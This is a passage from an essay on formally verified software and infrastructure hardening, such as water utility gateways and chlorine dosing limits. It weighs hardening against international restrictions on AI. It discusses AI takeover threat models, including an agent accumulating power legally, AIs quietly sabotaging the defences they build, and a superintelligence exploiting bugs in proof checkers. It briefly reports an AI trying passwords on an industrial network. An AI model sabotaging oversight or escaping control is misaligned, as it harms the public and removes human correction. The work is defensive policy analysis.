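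A smaller project is closer to what a water company needs. WireGuard, a program used in some industrial control systems, creates an encrypted tunnel between two machines. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that carry out WireGuard's handshake, which sets up the tunnel. Galois and its partner Math, Inc. will attempt this separately, Galois in Rocq and Math, Inc. in Lean. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, the job would take about 2.4 person-years, but the partners hope to do it in days or weeks. If they fail, they will publish exactly where they got stuck. RAND, an American research institute, conceived the project and is paying for it through its Center for AI, Security and Technology.

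A verified handshake would still not settle which machines should be allowed to connect. ARIA's call suggests verifying the part of a WireGuard network that makes this decision. For example, if a utility dismisses an engineer and cancels the engineer's laptop key, the proof should guarantee that no pumping station keeps accepting the laptop because its list is out of date.

DARPA has moved on from the HACMS trials to equipment already in service. SC Media's *DARPA's quantum-age playbook*, an opinion article, reports that DARPA and the US Air Force are applying formal methods to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. The work is part of DARPA's Resilient Software Systems effort, which encourages companies to share the cost of upgrading old military systems. The article reports no test results, so the Reaper work shows that the Air Force is interested, but not yet that formal methods work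 on such a large existing system.

Several other projects on DARPA's list address particular barriers. TRACTOR aims to translate old C programs into Rust automatically, CPM aims to divide existing software into compartments with limited privileges, and ARCOS aims to speed up certification. DARPA said in April 2025 that many of its tools had reached the armed services, but that much broader adoption was needed.

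Verification is easier to adopt in a new system than in one already in use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built data centres that could protect AI models from the most capable states. The design divides each centre into separate areas, with one-way links and formally verified protocols for communication between them. It has as few features as possible, limited connectivity and fixed software. A company building a new data centre can plan around those restrictions, but a hospital can't easily impose them on equipment its staff already use.

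### Cheaper protection

Most operators could improve their security sooner by other means. The times below are rough estimates for a small utility.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | most memory errors in new code | logic bugs, crashes, harmful valid commands | years, as suppliers replace products |
| Isolating old software | an intruder spreading to other systems | damage inside the compartment | months |
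| One-way link | anything entering through that link | USB sticks and other connections | weeks to months |
| Manual fallback | a long outage | the initial failure | weeks, then regular practice |
| Physical limits on equipment | the worst damage, whatever the cause | lesser damage, stolen data | weeks to years |
| Verified gateway | forged or malformed messages | stolen passwords, blocked messages | probably not before 2028 |

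Memory-safe languages are the closest substitute for proof. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, and the program checks for others as it runs. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in such languages. They left most of the old code unchanged. Android's record is far better evidence of results at scale than any verification project has produced. However, a Rust program usually stops when it detects an attempt to write outside a buffer, which is acceptable in a photo viewer but not in a pump controller. A proof that the program never crashes would rule out such stops too.

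A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A treatment works can use one to send readings to the office, and no software flaw at either end will let the office send anything back. Unlike a firewall, it has no rules to misconfigure. But it can't be used where commands have to travel in both directions, and it doesn't stop a contractor from plugging in an infected laptop.

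Manual operation proved useful in Ukraine in December 2015, when attackers used stolen credentials to take over the controls of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Verified control software would also have carried out the attackers' commands. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

Idaho National Laboratory's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, starts from the damage an attack could do. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail and work out exactly how the organisation delivers them. They then change the equipment so that no digital command can cause the worst outcomes. Steffenson argues that a single redesign looks increasingly affordable as the cost of constant monitoring and repair rises, but doesn't suggest disconnecting everything. The redesign may reduce efficiency, and engineers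 can only prevent the disasters they think of.

### What should one water utility do first?

Suppose a utility supplies 60,000 people with 10 million litres of water a day. It has one treatment works, twelve pumping stations and a control room that sends them commands over the internet. Its tanks hold 5 million litres, enough for half a day.

Staff should start by removing every connection that nobody needs, such as one that lets anyone on the internet reach a controller. This costs very little and can begin the same day. The office needs readings from the treatment works but doesn't need to send commands back, so a one-way link can replace the two-way connection between them. At Monterrey, such a link would have prevented Claude from trying passwords on the industrial system from the office network.

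**Limit the worst damage.** Adding far too much chlorine could harm people, and the concentration depends on two quantities:

```
concentration = chlorine added per minute / water flow per minute
```

The waterworks normally adds 7 grams of chlorine to 7,000 litres of water each minute, which gives 1 milligram per litre. If the dosing pump can deliver 70 grams a minute, an intruder could raise the concentration to 10 milligrams per litre. A smaller pump that delivers at most 21 grams a minute would limit it to 3 at the normal flow, below the American limit of 4. The concentration could still rise if the flow fell, so engineers should also wire a switch into the pump's power supply that stops the pump when the flow drops below 5,250 litres a minute, the point at which 21 grams a minute gives exactly 4 milligrams per litre. Even an intruder who controlled every computer in the utility could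 not exceed this concentration, but they could still turn the dosing off, so the works also needs a separate chlorine alarm.

The utility should then practise running the pumps by hand. If two crews work separately and each needs 45 minutes per station, including the drive, they can reach all twelve in four and a half hours, well before the tanks run dry. The crews couldn't run the pumps by hand for weeks, but doing it for a shorter time would let engineers restore the control system.

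A utility should replace passwords with physical security keys, and any remote-access software that no longer gets updates with a supported product. Replacing all the controllers at once would cost too much, but the utility can wait until each one wears out and then buy one that checks who is sending a command.

The control room's old software may have to stay, so it should run on a separate network with only the connections it needs. Each pumping station should have its own network too, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't move directly to the next. Billing and reporting software can remain unverified as long as it has no route to the pumps.

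The gateway at each pumping station should be verified first. Attackers can reach it from the internet, and one flaw would expose all twelve stations because they use the same device. Gateways are also common targets. Verizon's 2025 report found that VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network accounted for 22% of the cases in which attackers exploited a software flaw. The small program that starts a pump before a tank overflows should come next, since its specification is short and a mistake could cause a flood.

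The utility would buy these components, since it couldn't realistically write the proofs itself. It should ask the seller which theorem the proof establishes, what the proof assumes, and whether a computer rechecks the proof for every release. It should ask now, even though verification comes last on the list, because a controller it buys next year may still be running in the 2040s.

A government or research funder should set different priorities from those of a single utility. Every utility has to find and remove its own unnecessary connections, but one team can verify a gateway that thousands of utilities then buy. A national programme can therefore make verification one of the first things it funds, even if a small water company installs the verified gateway only after most other measures.

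## Can hardening replace restrictions on AI agents?

If a national programme got every water utility, hospital and bank in the country to run verified software, an unconstrained AI agent could no longer break into them by sending malformed data. The country might still need to restrict AI agents, depending on what else such an agent could do.

### What would verified software stop?

| Way of doing harm | Effect of verified software | What an agent could still do |
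|---|---|---|
| Hacking infrastructure | blocks the attacks that the theorems cover | use a stolen password, or attack hardware or unverified code |
| Stealing money, data or AI models | blocks thefts that exploit verified code | deceive the people who hold the keys |
| Making biological weapons | slows, by protecting the software that screens DNA orders | order an unlisted sequence, or find a supplier that doesn't screen |
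| Persuasion and fraud | slows impersonation, leaves the rest untouched | tell convincing lies |
| Physical attack | blocks the hijacking of verified machines | buy its own machines or hire people |
| Gaining power lawfully | leaves untouched | trade, take jobs, fund politicians |

A lie can be a well-formed message, so a parser will accept it. Verified signing software could establish that a call came from a finance director's phone, which would protect a clerk from an AI that imitates the director's voice. It wouldn't help if the AI had persuaded the real director to make the call. A drone built like DARPA's quadcopter would be very hard to hijack, but an agent with money could buy its own drones.

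Hardening has the most trouble with an agent that gains power legally, because the agent doesn't have to breach anyone's security. Suppose an agent starts with $1 million and doubles its money every year by trading and selling software. After ten years it has about $1 billion, which it can spend on staff, data centres and political campaigns. All its payments are properly authorised and its contracts are carried out as agreed, so verified software would protect its property as reliably as anyone else's.

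Blocking the hacking route still helps against an agent that tries other routes. An agent that can hack might copy itself onto thousands of machines in an afternoon, whereas one that has to recruit people or build a business will probably need months or years and will leave witnesses and bank records.

### Armour for the sheep

Some people think hardening could be enough, or nearly enough, because no agent can do harm without a vulnerable target. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) comes close to this view. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one ending, a company called OpenBrain wrongly believes its AI is loyal, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes that ending.

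*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes Vitalik Buterin as wanting defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Stopping every attacker would require one dominant power to watch everybody, which rival countries wouldn't accept, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Protecting the targets avoids both problems. Buterin also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit air filters and sensors in buildings by then. He doesn't promise a clean victory, and admits that his arguments are stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive.

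Kokotajlo would also prefer hardening where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He would decide case by case. Software is one of the better candidates for hardening, far better than the human body.

A harder problem is that AI would build most of the defences. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski objected that all the best AIs in *AI 2027* are on the same side, so they could produce poor defences or none. Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on whether a missing defence was sabotage or an honest difference of opinion.

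Verification does better than most defences here. An AI can't pass off a bad proof as a good one if people understand the theorem and the proof checker is sound. Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that a superintelligence would attack those two conditions, by exploiting bugs in the checker or by offering tools whose guarantees people misunderstand. Lean's kernel flaw and the many theorems that prove too little show that both worries are plausible. Running several independently written checkers would reduce the risk from bugs, but it wouldn't help people who have misread the theorem.

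Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about speed. Kokotajlo thought that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. Davidson replied that six months matters little if installing defences and taking over the world both take years.

### Defence that arrives too late

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that hardening is worthwhile but insufficient. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They expect AI to help create some weapons that are cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Superintelligence might also bring entirely new threats, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological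 manipulation. They accept that people may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems, but expect AI to be able to attack those systems before it has finished hardening them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes a more general version of this argument. Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, as might have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Inventions can't be undone, so a civilisation that draws a black ball survives only if it can stop almost everyone from using it. Bostrom left open whether the urn contains any black balls. He wrote that, in an extreme case, protection might require everyone to wear a device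 that continuously uploads sound and video. Buterin wants to avoid this kind of surveillance.

Verified software might make AI hacking a grey ball instead of a black one, but a single black ball of another kind would be enough. Scher and colleagues call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Suppose AI leads to n dangerous technologies, and each has an independent chance f of being impossible to defend against in time. Then:

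```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^n
```

For this to reach 95%, f must be about 26% with ten technologies, or about 6% with 50. Scher and colleagues estimate neither f nor the number of technologies, so their conclusion is a judgement, though a reasonable one if biological weapons already count.

They propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The agreement would also have to restrict research, because better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need only 10^22 after:

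```
log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years
```

Anyone could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement, and that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

Their warning about timing already looks right for software. AI now exploits flaws better than nearly all human experts, while water utilities are still waiting for a verified gateway. But the existence of such AI also limits what a halt to training could achieve. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as training, which would be more invasive. Defenders therefore need to harden their systems against hacking even if a halt begins tomorrow.

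### Resilience either way

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience should be at the centre of AI safety, whatever governments decide about restrictions. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to work on resilience. They call it the most neglected defence today and alignment only one part of what is needed. They also think that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that AI's abilities will determine what happens to society. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing the growth of those abilities.

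Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and expect this to limit the overall pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already taken a similar view in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on restricting access to them.

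They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. AI has made rapid progress on checkable tasks, for example by proving the Riemann hypothesis. But in one of Kapoor and colleagues' tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

If AI remains better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at open-ended ones, it will produce exploits and proofs faster than specifications can be written and software installed. A computer can check a proof, and it can test an exploit by seeing whether the target crashes. Deciding what a hospital's prescription system should guarantee is open-ended, and so is persuading thousands of small utilities to install verified software. Governments that want hardened infrastructure should therefore start on specifications and installation now, before they know how good AI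 provers will become.

This position is less useful if a black ball appears. Better hospitals and verified computers would reduce the damage from many disasters, but they might not save a society from a weapon that nobody can defend against. Kapoor and colleagues could still support restrictions in that case, since they object only to relying on them.

### Buterin's stopgaps

Buterin has accepted that defence may not be enough on its own. In January 2025 he wrote that the most compelling objection to his original d/acc essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that if human-level AI was three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, the world also had to "slow down the bad".

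He preferred legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could shut down other people's chips while exempting its own army's. Laptops and other consumer devices would be unaffected.

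Buterin called both measures "temporary stopgaps". The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite is consistent with his view, because it would cancel out a 90% cut in about two years. This might take longer, since researchers also need chips to discover better methods.

Buterin has since moved somewhat further towards restriction. In November 2026 he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026). But he strongly opposes leaving the restraint to whichever company is ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he criticises what Alexander calls "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes too dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. He argues that everyone believes they are the good side, so a plan that works only for the good side will start a race. He says he has only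 medium confidence in his own view.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises Buterin's alternatives, which include spreading defensive AI tools widely and physically dividing a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation holds all of them. He also sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights, which fits his dislike of concentrated power. But publishing weights makes hardening more urgent, because attackers get the models too.

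### Chips that can enforce a rule

Hardening can also make restrictions work better. Countries won't limit their own AI for long if they can't tell whether others are cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check, aimed at projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
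- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

Inspectors would ask a data centre's owner to declare what the centre had run, check the declaration, and look for any work it left out. For example, if the declared work should have used 12 megawatts and the meters recorded 20, the owner would have to explain the other 8.

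Several imperfect checks can together catch most cheating. If each of the six checks had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the violation would escape them all 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). In practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, because a state that intimidates whistleblowers will also intimidate the people inspectors interview.

Baker and colleagues think countries could probably get around the methods that use chips, recording devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. As with benchtop DNA machines, the equipment's owner may want the check to fail. Formal verification could help with parts of these methods, such as the software that starts the chip and records what it runs. It couldn't show that the factory built the chip as designed, so Baker and colleagues also want ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with the design.

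A rule can be useless even if compliance with it is checked perfectly. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of calculations doesn't show that it is safe. This is the specification problem again, but here governments write the specification.

Restrictions also fail if somebody steals the model. *AI Security Priorities* ranks areas of AI security by importance, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Protecting models with secure hardware while they run came fourth, tamper-proof modules for storing weights came eighth, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. All three could make it harder for a thief to take a model, or for a model to copy itself to an outside computer. However, the report found that cost and a lack of skilled staff can delay even existing fixes. Some of the people who wrote the report work for companies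 that would profit from its recommendations.

Secure computers also protect their owners against enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose letting countries escalate from sanctions to other ways of disrupting a forbidden AI project, which could presumably include hacking it. A project that ran on well-verified machines would be much harder to hack, and governments might have to choose between giving up and using physical force.

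### What could defenders do with an extra year?

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking that they comply. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

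Defenders could use the year too. Every utility could disconnect exposed controllers and give its staff security keys, since both take only weeks. A verified gateway would take longer, because nobody sells one yet.

A slowdown might also delay the AI provers that defenders rely on. Whether this matters depends on which part of hardening takes longest:

```
years exposed = years to harden − years until attackers are capable
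```

Suppose attackers will be capable of breaching the systems in two years. Installing verified software takes four years, and writing the proofs takes another three months with next year's AI or six months with today's. Without a slowdown, the systems are exposed for 4.25 − 2 = 2.25 years. A one-year slowdown that also leaves defenders with today's AI reduces this to 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 years, because defenders gain twelve months and lose only three to slower proof writing. If proofs still took as long as seL4's did, a slowdown could easily delay defenders by more time than it gave them.

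Whether proof-writing could continue under a restriction also depends on the restriction's details. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing safe, specialised ones, so proof-writing could continue during a halt. Larsen and Dean would move computing power towards uses such as safety research, which could include proofs about infrastructure.

### Would hardening make restrictions less popular?

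Visible success in hardening infrastructure could persuade politicians that the danger from AI is under control. A demonstration in which hackers fail to break into a power station would probably get news coverage, and few viewers will ask whether the same defence works against biological weapons. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. In a similar debate about car safety, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American rules hadn't reduced deaths, because protected drivers took more risks. Later studies mostly found that riskier driving cancelled out much less of the benefit than he had claimed.

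Pessimism about restrictions can also be partly self-fulfilling. ARIA turned to resilience partly because it thought timely international agreement had become less likely. One British agency's decision won't change those odds much, but agreement would become even less likely if every influential funder and government reasoned the same way.

On the other hand, a country that is hard to attack takes less of a risk when it agrees to slow down. Suppose each of two countries chooses whether to slow down or race, and one of them values the outcomes as follows:

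| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is the better choice when:

```
3p + 0 × (1 − p) > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),   so p > 1/2
```

If hardening makes being cheated less disastrous, and raises that payoff from 0 to 0.5, the same calculation gives p > 1/3, so the country needs less trust in its rival before it will slow down. But hardening may also make a race less dangerous. If it raises that payoff from 1 to 1.5 too, the threshold returns to one half.

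Verified software mainly protects a country from being hacked, which matters most if a rival has cheated on an agreement and gained stronger agents. But the main danger of a race may be that one side loses control of its own AI, which could use persuasion, biology or lawful trade instead of hacking. If so, hardening should make agreement somewhat easier, provided that governments understand how little it protects them from these other dangers.

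### Do better provers bring the danger closer?

The models that wrote the large proofs of 2026 can also write software and find flaws. Training a model to prove theorems may improve those abilities too. Such training is convenient because a proof checker marks every answer automatically.

Proofs could also speed up AI research more directly. Researchers at AI companies have to spend time checking the code their AI agents write, and they could safely skip much of that work if the code came with a proof that it did what they wanted. This would be a serious drawback for Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. The effect would be smaller if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap between checkable and open-ended work, because choosing which experiments to run is open-ended.

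A defender who refused to use AI provers wouldn't slow this down much. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' reasoning and programming, as ARIA recognised when it dropped its machine-learning grant. For the same reason, public money for better general-purpose provers would probably add little to either the danger or the defence.

Funding specifications and installation is safer. If a government paid nurses, engineers and programmers to agree on exactly what an infusion pump must never do, their work would make any future prover more useful to hospitals but would do almost nothing to help an AI company build a more powerful model.
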